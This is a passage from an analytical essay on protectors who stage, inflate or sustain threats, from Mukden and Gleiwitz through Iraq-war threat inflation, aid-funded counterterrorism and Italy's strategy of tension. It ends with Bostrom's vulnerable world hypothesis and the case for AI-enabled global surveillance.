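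The bargain does fail if grave threats are rarer. If they occur in one year out of 20, only 9.5 per cent of the unchecked protector's warnings are true. The expected loss from ignoring a warning is less than the price of protection, so subjects should ignore every warning, including the true ones. With independent checks, about half of the warnings would be true, and subjects should pay. An honest protector therefore has good reason to want checks, because without them people can't tell it from a dishonest one.

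The example assumes that subjects know how often the protector gives false warnings. In practice they have to guess that as well.

### Staged attacks

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a bomb beside the Japanese-owned railway they guarded near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-east China. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, took the city by morning and went on to occupy the rest of Manchuria. Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji had planned the operation without the approval of the government in Tokyo.

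The first good evidence was that a southbound train crossed the spot soon after the explosion and arrived in Mukden on time. A League of Nations inquiry led by Lord Lytton concluded in 1932 that the damage could not justify the army's attack, which was not legitimate self-defence. But it did not say who planted the bomb, and it allowed that the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. Witnesses described the plot at the Tokyo war crimes trial after 1945. In 1956 one of the plotters, Hanaya Tadashi, published his own account.

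On the evening of 31 August 1939, the day before Germany invaded Poland, an SS officer named Alfred Naujocks led a group of men who seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. To make it look as if Poles had been there, they left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. The next day Hitler told the German parliament that there had been 14 border incidents overnight and that German troops were now returning fire.

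Naujocks described the operation in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials in November 1945. A prisoner's confession would be weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supports this one. Erwin Lahousen, a German military intelligence officer, testified that his service had been told to supply Polish uniforms for an SS operation. Captured notes of a speech on 22 August also record Hitler telling his generals that he would give a propaganda reason for starting the war, whether or not it was plausible.

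Mukden won the Japanese army a great deal of support at home, where newspapers repeated its version of events. Gleiwitz apparently won Hitler much less support, since foreign reporters in Berlin found little enthusiasm for the war. In both cases the full story came out after the government had lost a war and its enemies could question the people involved. Governments that win usually keep control of their archives, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common staged attacks are.

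Responsibility for the Russian apartment bombings of September 1999 is still disputed. Four bombs wrecked apartment buildings in Buynaksk, Moscow and Volgodonsk and killed about 300 people. The government blamed militants based in Chechnya and sent the army back there. Vladimir Putin's approval rating rose from 31 per cent in August, when he became prime minister, to about 80 per cent in November.

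The official account blames a real enemy. Islamist fighters from Chechnya had invaded the neighbouring region of Dagestan in August. Prosecutors concluded that Khattab, an Arab commander in Chechnya, had organised the bombings, and that recruits from other parts of the North Caucasus had carried them out. Khattab denied involvement. In 2004 a Moscow court sentenced two of the recruits, Adam Dekkushev and Yusuf Krymshamkhalov, to life in prison after a closed trial.

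Those who suspect the FSB, the Russian security service, rely heavily on what happened in Ryazan. On 22 September residents saw strangers carrying sacks into the basement of their building. Police found a detonator, and their first test of the sacks indicated the explosive hexogen. The journalist David Satter reports that police then caught suspects who produced FSB identity cards. The interior minister said that the police had prevented an attack. Shortly afterwards, on 24 September, the FSB's director, Nikolai Patrushev, announced that the incident had been a training exercise and that the sacks contained sugar.

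The speaker of parliament had also announced an explosion in Volgodonsk three days before the bombing there, though he later said he meant a different, smaller blast. Parliament rejected a proposal for an inquiry, and a private commission got few answers from the state. Two of the commission's members died in 2003, one shot and the other apparently poisoned, but nobody has proved that they were killed for their work on the bombings.

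The Ryazan incident is hard to explain as a drill, but it doesn't show who planted the four bombs that went off. The state's secrecy is also suspicious, though a security service might hide the records of a bungled exercise too. This evidence makes it reasonable to suspect the FSB, but it doesn't establish the agency's guilt. Russians had even less evidence in the autumn of 1999, when they were forming their opinions of Putin.

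### The case against Iraq

Exaggerating an enemy the public already dislikes is safer than staging an attack, because the people who carry out a staged attack may talk. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a long tradition of overstatement by leaders who need to prepare the public for sacrifice. According to a well-known account, Senator Arthur Vandenberg advised President Truman in 1947 to scare the country if he wanted support for aid to Greece and Turkey.

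The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, accused George W. Bush's administration of inflating the threat from Iraq to win support for the invasion of March 2003. Every assessment of a threat involves some uncertainty, so he listed four signs that distinguish inflation from ordinary caution:

1. Officials make claims that disinterested experts would not consider plausible.
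2. They consistently assume the worst on questions that have little to do with one another.
3. They demand less proof of alarming reports than of reassuring ones.
4. They argue in a circle, for example by using Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

Kaufmann found all four in the case for war, and put most weight on a change in the subject of the debate. Before 2002 Americans had mainly discussed whether Iraq would attack its neighbours, and most experts thought American power could contain it. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraqi nuclear weapons would be "unusable because any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration". In 2002 the administration began to argue that Saddam would attack the United States itself, perhaps through terrorists, whatever the consequences for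 himself. Many Democrats who had trusted containment to protect Kuwait would not trust it to protect American cities, and the party split. The change raised *R*, the harm people expected from the enemy, without any new evidence about Iraq's weapons.

People inside the government already doubted some of the administration's evidence. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney described as credible a report that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi officer in Prague, although the FBI and the CIA had rejected it months earlier. Officials quoted Hussein Kamel, a former head of Iraq's weapons programmes who had defected in 1995, on how Iraq had lied to inspectors, but left out his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration published part of a secret intelligence estimate but withheld 40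 caveats and dissents until July 2003, after the invasion.

In polls in late 2002, 70 to 90 per cent of Americans believed that Saddam would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003.

Kaufmann argued that the press and the opposition had not corrected the claims partly because the White House controlled the secret intelligence and had more authority with the public than its critics. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq that year, and none questioned what officials said about its nuclear programme. In two weeks of network television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 people quoted were American officials, and 4 per cent were Americans who expressed scepticism. The shock of September 11 probably also made people less critical.

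Most of these conditions are always present in American politics, so they can't fully explain why this debate went so badly. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in an exchange with Kaufmann (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005, *Selling the Market Short?*). In later work with Jennifer Lobasz, Krebs argued that leading Democrats had already accepted Bush's description of September 11 as the start of a war on terror, which left them few acceptable ways to object.

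The failure to find the weapons reduced public belief in the claims surprisingly little. A year after the invasion, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons. In a July 2003 poll that Kaufmann cites, 50 per cent said they would be less likely to accept such claims from Bush in future, but 45 per cent said they would be as likely as before. Party loyalty probably explains some of this, but it is also what we would expect from the warning example if people think the next threat could do great harm.

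### What officials believed

Later evidence contradicts Kaufmann's claim that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission, which Bush appointed and which had access to the classified record, concluded in its *Case Study* (2005) that the agencies' main assessments of Iraq's weapons were all wrong. Nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. According to the commission, most agencies also thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, though Kaufmann had written that CIA analysts did not think so. Iraq said truthfully that the tubes were for rockets, but analysts treated this as a cover story.

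The commission's account weakens the second of Kaufmann's signs. Ten unrelated honest mistakes, each equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, would all exaggerate it only about once in 1,000 times. But these mistakes were related, because analysts had begun with a reasonable guess that Iraq was hiding weapons and gradually came to require proof that it was not. An assumption like that can bias every conclusion in the same direction without anyone lying.

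Captured Iraqi records help explain why the assumption that Iraq still had banned weapons survived. In War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, the historian Samuel Helfont writes that Iraq hid some weapons after the 1991 war, then destroyed them in secret and kept no records. When it later admitted to parts of this, the Americans took the admissions as further proof of dishonesty. American spies intercepted orders to clean a site before an inspection, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the United Nations as evidence of concealment. But the Iraqis feared that inspectors would find traces of a programme that had ended long before.

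Helfont also corrects Kaufmann's view that serious cooperation between Saddam and al-Qaeda had always been implausible because bin Laden despised secular rulers. The records show that Iraqi officials met bin Laden in 1995 with Saddam's approval and discussed working together. The contact seems to have lapsed after 1996, and Iraq had no part in the attacks of 2001. The administration's claim was therefore false, though the idea of such cooperation was not absurd.

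Historians still disagree about motives. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. Melvyn Leffler, Robert Jervis and others think that officials were badly frightened after September 11 and sincerely believed in the Iraqi threat. A second group thinks the weapons were a pretext for a war to preserve or extend American dominance. Stieb points out that the first view relies heavily on interviews and memoirs by officials who have an obvious interest in seeming sincere. Not all the insiders agree with it, however. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, doubted that the weapons were even the main cause of the war and called them "the public face" put on it. (Tenet had an interest too, since his agency had produced the mistaken estimate.)

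The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment challenged this finding, citing a *Los Angeles Times* editorial about intelligence agents who had told the paper's reporters before the war that they felt pushed to support the administration's claims. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reports that the commission's co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, said the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers used the intelligence. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* shows that the CIA had drafted its public paper on Iraq's weapons long before the agencies compiled their formal estimate.

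In 2008, a Senate committee published a report comparing officials' speeches about Iraq with the intelligence. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee found that the intelligence supported many general statements about Iraq's weapons, although officials had sometimes sounded more certain than the analysts. It found no support for some specific claims, such as one about underground weapons facilities that could survive conventional air strikes. The intelligence contradicted the suggestion that Saddam was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States. The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5, and some Republicans complained that it had ignored similar statements by Democrats.

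The administration probably believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but misled the public about how good the evidence was and how likely Saddam was to attack. For someone deciding whether to trust the next warning, an honest false alarm is as bad as a dishonest one, because both raise $f$. But the remedies differ, because punishing liars would not deter officials who have convinced themselves that the threat is real.

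### Checks and their weaknesses

Kaufmann proposed reducing politicians' control over intelligence by appointing fewer of them to the agencies and letting agency heads serve longer. This can work. In 2007 the American agencies published their judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, which undercut the Bush administration's warnings. But independence wouldn't have removed the assumption that misled analysts about Iraq, and the commission noted that other countries' major intelligence services had made the same mistake. Agencies also have their own reason to be alarmist, since the public blames them far more for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes.

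Independent assessors can also be right and have no effect. Between November 2002 and February 2003, United Nations inspectors made more than 760 inspections at about 500 Iraqi sites and reported no evidence of active weapons programmes. Crail's sources said neither the agencies nor the administration appeared to have revisited the October estimate. Cheney said the head of the nuclear inspectors was wrong. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52 to 36 per cent. A chapter from the Cato Institute adds that special interests dominate debates about danger. An arms manufacturer gains a lot from a large threat, while each taxpayer would save only a little if someone showed that it was small.

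An expiry date makes a power lapse unless someone renews it, even if nobody knows the truth about the threat. How well this works depends on who can renew the power. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him.

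The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed making states of emergency progressively harder to renew. As he described it in The American Prospect, the president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. A majority of both houses could then extend it for two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about six months, slightly more than a fifth of either house could end the emergency. Ackerman said he was not committed to the exact numbers.

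Ackerman's rule would have affected some American laws. In December 2005, the House of Representatives voted 251 to 174, or 59 per cent, to renew the expiring parts of the Patriot Act. That is less than the majority his rule requires at the second vote, and further below what it requires four years into an emergency. Members might have voted differently under his rule.

Ackerman proposed emergency powers that would let the government detain suspects for a limited time on less evidence than courts normally require. Critics objected to giving the government any special emergency powers. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, thought it wrong to lock people up without good reason to suspect them individually, and doubted that legislators would protect unpopular minorities. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed setting the ordinary constitution aside in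 times of danger. Ackerman replied in *This Is Not a War* that without temporary emergency powers, repeated attacks could lead to permanent and much broader losses of rights.

If the danger is real and lasts for years, rising thresholds could also let a small minority end emergency powers while they are still needed. Nor do they help against decisions that can't be reversed. In October 2002, 296 of the 435 members of the House, or 68 per cent, voted to authorise the invasion of Iraq. That would have fallen short of Ackerman's third threshold, but the war might already have begun before a vote at that threshold took place. A government can also put emergency powers into ordinary law by a simple majority, as France did in 2017.

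Above all, legislators are often as frightened and poorly informed as everyone else. In July 2016, days after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 489 votes to 26, a far larger majority than any of Ackerman's thresholds would have required. The attack was real, but a staged one would probably have produced a similar vote, since the deputies had only a few days to learn who was behind it.

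## Real dangers that a protector provokes, sponsors or leaves in place

A protector doesn't have to stage an attack if a real enemy will keep attacking, and nobody can expose a real enemy as invented. If the protector earns money and support only while the danger lasts, he loses both by ending it. His best outcome may be an enemy that survives but never becomes strong enough to beat him.

Suppose the enemy's strength is $x$. Each unit of strength brings the protector 6 a year in taxes, aid or loyalty, while the enemy's attacks cost him $x^2$. His yearly gain is

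$$6x - x^2$$

His gain is largest at $x = 3$, where it is 9. With no enemy he gains nothing, and if the enemy's strength passes 6 he would be better off with no enemy. Such a protector fights hard whenever the enemy grows beyond 3, so the battles and casualties are real. When the enemy is weaker than that, he leaves it alone or helps it recover. Leaving it alone is a borderline case under Tilly's test for a racketeer, but helping it recover clearly makes him one.

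### The Mafia and distrust

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that the protection mafiosi sell is often a real service. He relied largely on trial records and the confessions of former members. A cattle breeder told him that when a butcher came to buy an animal, each man knew the other wanted to cheat him, so both paid a percentage to a third man whom they trusted to punish a cheat.

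The third man's income depends on the other two continuing to distrust each other. If they dealt honestly for long enough, they would stop paying him. Gambetta concluded that a mafioso gains from adding a little distrust to the market, for instance by occasionally letting a cheat go unpunished.

Protection can also create its own demand. Suppose thieves rob each of ten shops once a year. If eight owners buy protection and the thieves concentrate on the other two, those two will each be robbed five times a year. They will then want protection too, even if no mafioso has threatened them.

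Other writers see the Mafia mainly as extortion. In 1991 mafiosi murdered Libero Grassi, a Palermo clothing manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay them. Gambetta accepted that extortion happens but pointed out that it doesn't explain why some customers seek out a mafioso. The economist Oriana Bandiera later found more Mafia activity in Sicilian towns where the end of feudalism had divided the land among more owners, who needed someone to guard it. This supports the view that mafiosi met a real demand. There is less evidence that they deliberately keep distrust alive, mostly Gambetta's reasoning and individual stories.

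### Paying governments to fight terrorists

Bapat (2011), in *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent*, modelled the same incentive for governments that receive American military aid because terrorists operate on their territory. Here the customer is a foreign government. Each round of the model goes like this:

1. The United States decides how much military aid to give the host government.
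2. The host attacks the terrorists, merely defends itself, or negotiates.
3. An attack may destroy the group. If the host only defends itself, the terrorists decide whether to strike at the centre of its power. If it negotiates, they accept or reject a deal.
4. After a deal, the United States decides whether to keep paying.

The rounds continue until the host destroys the group, settles with it or loses control of the country. Aid makes victory more likely but ends once the host wins. If the aid is worth 5 a year to the host and a contained terrorist group costs it 3, winning would leave it 2 a year worse off, even if the victory cost nothing. A deal might also end the aid, so the host has less reason to make one. The host therefore defends itself and the conflict continues.

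The United States may keep paying even if it understands this, because a host without aid might collapse or offer the terrorists a share of power. In Bapat's account, American aid doesn't disarm terrorists but keeps them out of government.

Bapat tested the model on terrorist groups active between 1997 and 2006. American military aid was associated with a 59 per cent increase in how long a group survived. The increase was 83 per cent where the host shared American positions on foreign policy, which fits his expectation that Washington forgives friendly governments for failing. But the United States may give more aid to countries with tougher terrorists. Bapat tried to correct for this using the host's population and type of government, but both can affect a group's survival directly.

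A later test used yearly data up to 2013 and added British, French and German aid. Compared with no aid, an average amount of American, British or French aid lengthened a typical group's life by 30 to 35 per cent, and German aid by 128 per cent. In the estimates for the three European donors, military aid from other countries shortened groups' lives, perhaps because a host was less likely to lose that aid if it defeated the group. These estimates depend on few events, since only 69 of 487 groups collapsed between 1990 and 2013. The test also used each donor's total government spending to separate the effect of aid from its causes. That figure is the same for every recipient in a given year, so it could reflect other worldwide changes over the period.

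Andrew Boutton's work helps identify which governments have the strongest motive to keep terrorists around. *US foreign aid, interstate rivalry, and incentives for counterterrorism cooperation* (2014) finds that American aid reduced terrorism in countries without a rival state but increased it in countries with one. *Of terrorism and revenue* (2019) finds that aid also increased terrorism under personalist dictators, who need outside money to pay off people who might overthrow them. Both kinds of government have a use for the money that matters more to them than defeating terrorists.

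Aid can also increase terrorism without anyone intending it. In another article, Boutton argues that insecure leaders who count on military aid feel safe enough to push their opponents out of power, and the opponents respond with violence. In *Paying Them to Hate US*, Dimant, Krieger and Meierrieks (2023) studied 174 countries from 1968 to 2018 and estimated that doubling aid for military financing and training raised the risk of anti-American terrorism by 7.9 percentage points, about half the average risk. Such aid was also associated with weaker armed forces, more corruption and more exclusion of some groups from power. People who resented their government could then blame the United States for supporting it.

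Boris Brekhov doubts that diverted aid always means failure. In *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), he treats American dealings with Pakistan and Yemen as a long-term bargain in which the donor accepts some diversion in return for cooperation. In *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, Stephen Biddle adds that anyone who delegates security to another government should expect imperfect results. Together, the aid studies are fairly good evidence that military aid often fails to end terrorism, but they do little to show that recipients fail on purpose.

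Boutton (2015), in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, recommends basing aid on a government's effort against terrorism rather than on how much terrorism it has. That would remove the reward for letting terrorism continue, but donors would then have to measure effort, and evidence of effort can be faked. Colombia's army rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas, and some soldiers murdered civilians and dressed them as guerrillas to collect the rewards. The country's special peace court counted at least 6,402 such victims between 2002 and 2008.

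### Saleh and al-Qaeda

Ali Abdullah Saleh, who ruled North Yemen and then the united country from 1978 to 2012, is a common example of a leader who profited from terrorists. He used Islamist veterans of the Afghan war against southern socialists in Yemen's 1994 civil war. American aid rose after al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Aden in 2000, killing 17 sailors. By 2005 the threat seemed smaller, and the United States cut some of the aid, partly because of corruption.

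In February 2006, 23 prisoners tunnelled out of a security-service prison in Sanaa. One of them, Nasser al-Wuhayshi, became the leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. American military aid to Yemen more than doubled the following year, and Boutton quotes a Yemeni official who said the group's failed attacks on aircraft "were a blessing for us".

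Boutton infers that the escapes, and Saleh's amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders, were partly a way to obtain aid. The timing fits, but no one has produced an order to let the prisoners go. Some guards may have sympathised with them or taken bribes, and Yemeni forces later killed or recaptured many of the escapees. The official's remark shows that the government benefited from the attacks, but not that it arranged them.

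There is better evidence that Saleh gave al-Qaeda a low priority. Leaked US cables describe his government sending US-trained counter-terrorism troops to fight the Houthis, a rebel movement in the north. When the United Nations imposed sanctions on him in 2014, it cited reports that, after leaving office, he had used al-Qaeda members to weaken his successor, though no court ever tested these allegations.

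### Assad's prisoners

Within weeks of the first large protests in March 2011, Bashar al-Assad's government released a few hundred prisoners, many of them Islamists, from Sednaya prison near Damascus. Wider amnesties followed in May and June. Several of the freed men, including Zahran Alloush of Jaysh al-Islam and Hassan Abboud of Ahrar al-Sham, soon led important rebel groups.

Assad's critics infer that he wanted an armed Islamist opposition because it would frighten minorities and foreign governments into preferring him. A former Syrian intelligence officer told the newspaper The National in 2014 that the regime had also helped the freed men form armed groups. The government had used jihadists before, letting many cross into Iraq after 2003 to fight the Americans.

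The government may have had a less sinister motive. Protesters were demanding the release of political prisoners, a large share of whom were Islamists, and a frightened government might have released the same men to calm religious conservatives. But the police kept arresting peaceful activists during the amnesties, which is hard to explain if the aim was conciliation. The arrests make more sense if the government feared peaceful opponents more than violent ones, though different security agencies could also have been pursuing conflicting aims. The releases are well documented, but the plan behind them remains a plausible inference that relies heavily on defectors' accounts.

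### Italy's strategy of tension

Far-right militants carried out a series of bombings in Italy from 1969. ANSA (2021) reports that historians see the bombings as part of a "strategy of tension" intended to keep the Communists out of national power. The idea was that frightened Italians would blame the left and turn to a harder government.

On 31 May 1972 an anonymous caller drew a patrol of carabinieri, Italy's military police, to an abandoned car near the village of Peteano. The car exploded and killed three of them. Investigators suspected left-wing militants and then a group of local criminals, whom the courts acquitted. In 1984 the neo-fascist Vincenzo Vinciguerra confessed, and courts later convicted carabinieri officers of obstructing the investigation.

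Vinciguerra said he meant the Peteano bombing as an attack on the state, though writers often cite it as a bombing by the state. In his account, officials protected him because an honest investigation would have exposed their links to other neo-fascists. He has not sought a shorter sentence, so he had little obvious reason to lie. If he is right, officials covered up the bombing and let the left take the blame, but they didn't order it.

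The courts have gone much further on the bomb that killed 85 people at Bologna railway station on 2 August 1980. Italy's highest criminal court upheld life sentences for two neo-fascists, Valerio Fioravanti and Francesca Mambro (Corte di Cassazione, 1995). It also upheld the convictions of two military intelligence officers, a former agent and Licio Gelli, the head of the secret Masonic lodge P2, for misdirecting the investigation. The convictions of three more bombers became final in 2007, January 2025 and July 2025, according to *La Strage di Bologna è una strage fascista* (Plazzi, 2025).

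The last of them was Paolo Bellini. In January 2026, the court published its reasons for upholding his conviction. According to L'Indipendente's *Strage di Bologna, dietro la bomba ci fu lo Stato* (2026), the court found that secret-service officials had coordinated the bombers on instructions from P2's leaders and that Gelli had financed the attack.

Some of these findings are more secure than others. The intelligence officers convicted of misdirection were alive to defend themselves, but Gelli and the three other men accused of being behind the bombing had died and never stood trial for it (ANSA, 2022). The court reached its conclusions about them while judging somebody else. Fioravanti and Mambro still deny planting the bomb, although they admit to other murders. The victims' association complains that the transport ministry's archives from the period have disappeared (Associazione tra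 i familiari delle vittime della strage alla stazione di Bologna, *Comunicazione letta dal Presidente Paolo Lambertini*, 2026).

Even if the court is right on every point, it blamed officials who answered to a secret network, not Italy's elected government. The bombings also failed to frighten voters away from the Communists, whose share of the vote rose from 27 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 1976. Many Italians had suspected the security services since the first large bombing, in Milan in 1969. People who suspect their protector of the attacks expect more harm from him (*P*) and have less reason to fear his rivals.

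### Starting a war to stay in power

Leaders can also provoke a foreign enemy. According to the theory of diversionary war, they start conflicts to distract people from trouble at home or to unite the country behind them.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands is the usual example. On 30 March 1982 the military government broke up a large protest in Buenos Aires. Three days later it seized the islands from Britain, and crowds cheered the country's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri. Britain recaptured them in June and Galtieri fell within days. The navy had, however, begun planning the invasion months before the protest. The generals may have hoped it would make them popular, but they wanted an easy victory and didn't expect Britain to fight.

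Studies have found mixed results on whether political trouble at home leads to conflict abroad. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job reported in 1986 that domestic politics strongly affected when American presidents used force. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis found little connection between political weakness and international disputes in 18 industrialised democracies from 1952 to 1988. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans (2003) found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis.

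One reason is that rally effects are mostly small, while a leader who loses a war may lose his life as well as his office. Leaders also have other options, such as arresting their opponents, raising wages or blaming a minority at home.

Potential targets can also see that an unpopular leader has more incentive to start a crisis, and give him fewer excuses. Suppose a leader's neighbours normally give him ten excuses for a crisis each year, and he acts on one. When he becomes unpopular, he would act on one in four, but his neighbours notice and give him only four. He still starts one crisis a year, so a researcher counting crises would conclude that unpopularity made no difference.

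Researchers have to look at how the targets behave to detect this. In 2005, Benjamin Fordham found some evidence that America's rivals were more cautious when its economy was doing badly. But targets can avoid only the disputes they have some control over. Diversion is more plausible where two countries have a long-running quarrel over territory, because a leader can find an excuse whenever he needs one.

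### Telling a sponsor from a struggling government

Foreign governments tend to punish states that sponsor terrorists and help states that merely fail to stop them. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues (2016), in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, point out that this gives a sponsor good reason to pose as a struggling host. The fact that an enemy survives, or that the protector benefits, can't settle which kind of state it is. Other evidence is more useful:

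| Explanation | Conduct toward the enemy | Results against other, similar enemies | If income no longer depends on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Supplies money, weapons, orders or warnings | Often good | Help for the enemy falls |
| Deliberate neglect | Passes up good chances to attack | Often good | Effort against the enemy rises |
| Incompetence | Tries and bungles | Poor | Little changes |
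| A hard problem | Tries competently | Good | Little changes |

From 2014 Pakistan's army fought hard against the Pakistani Taliban, who attacked Pakistan itself, but did much less against the Haqqani network, which used Pakistani territory to fight in Afghanistan. Incompetence doesn't easily explain the difference. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, America's top military officer, had called the network "a veritable arm" of Pakistan's intelligence service, which points to sponsorship.

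Pakistan may have had reasons for doing this other than American money. Boutton suggests that it feared facing India without American support and kept militants as insurance against an American withdrawal. Pakistan also wanted allies in Kabul, with or without American aid. The United States suspended most security aid in January 2018, yet the Afghan Taliban kept their refuges in Pakistan until they took Kabul in 2021. This suggests that aid was not the main motive, although Pakistan may have hoped to get it back.

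Records of payments and orders would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them while the sponsor is in power. Those who can't wait for these records can change how they pay the protector and see whether he behaves differently.

### When the enemy gets away

The case for containing an enemy rather than destroying it depends on the protector's ability to keep it contained. Suppose he gains 9 a year from leaving it in place, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that it escapes his control and he loses 300. His expected loss is 15 a year, which exceeds his gain, so he would do better to destroy it. A ruler who expects a coup this month if the money runs out may take the risk anyway, particularly if most of the damage would fall on his subjects, his successor or another country.

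A group strong enough to frighten people can usually find its own recruits and money, so it needs its sponsor less. Pakistan had sheltered the Afghan Taliban for years, but once they ruled Afghanistan, they gave refuge to the Pakistani Taliban. Attacks inside Pakistan increased, and by October 2025 the two countries' forces were fighting across the border.

Saleh tried to manage several enemies at once. After losing the presidency, he allied himself with the Houthis, whom he had fought in six wars, and helped them take the capital. They killed him in December 2017 when he tried to change sides again.

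Assad's fall had a similar history. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the rebels into Damascus in December 2024, had gone to Iraq in 2003 to fight the Americans, while Assad's government was letting volunteers cross the border. He spent years in prison in Iraq and returned to Syria in 2011 to fight Assad. He was not one of the prisoners freed from Sednaya.

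## The case for a central AI authority that protects people from one another

Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign because even the weakest can kill the strongest. But one person can usually kill only a few others before someone stops him, and states have coped with that using police, courts and locks. Some people who study advanced AI expect individuals to become far more dangerous, and argue that people will then need a protector with more power than any present government has. The argument goes like this:

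1. Advanced AI will make some means of mass killing cheap and easy to use.
2. Defences against some of them will come too late or cost too much.
3. The means will spread, because AI of a given ability gets cheaper to build every year.
4. Once enough people have the means, someone will use them, whatever the punishment.
5. Only an authority that acts before they spread, and can watch nearly everyone afterwards, can prevent this.
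6. Living under that authority would be less bad than the attacks.

The argument is that *R*, the harm people should expect from one another, will become enormous (steps 1 to 4), that no weaker protector can reduce it (step 5), and that *P*, the harm people suffer under the protector, will stay smaller than *R* (step 6).

### Bostrom's urn

The best-known version of this argument is older than today's AI systems. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care.

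In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist who discovered the easy method could not keep it secret for long, since he would have to explain the danger to his colleagues to stop them publishing, and others would find it anyway. No government could confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later an extortionist, a fanatic or someone merely curious would destroy a city.

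Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. The world is semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

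A black ball could do its damage in four ways:

| Type | Who causes the disaster | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few individuals who want destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
| 2a | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack or take risks | Weapons that let whoever strikes first win safely | Global governance |
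| 2b | Huge numbers of people who each do slight harm | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance, plus policing if the harm is hard to see |
| 0 | People who use a technology in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Caution, if everyone is cautious |

AI could fit several rows. A system that guided amateurs through making a virus would be a Type 1 danger. Bostrom mentions in a note that a race to build superhuman AI could be Type 2a, because a developer might launch an unsafe system for fear that a more reckless rival would launch first.

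Bostrom considers other remedies before turning to policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Making people less murderous would help surprisingly little. Suppose a new weapon might let each attacker kill anywhere from a million to ten billion people, a range of about 13 doublings, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the figure falls in one particular doubling, so it lowers the risk by about a thirteenth. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent.

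### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what policing would have to look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately.

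He calculates that the scheme would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For today's population, that is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks it might even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

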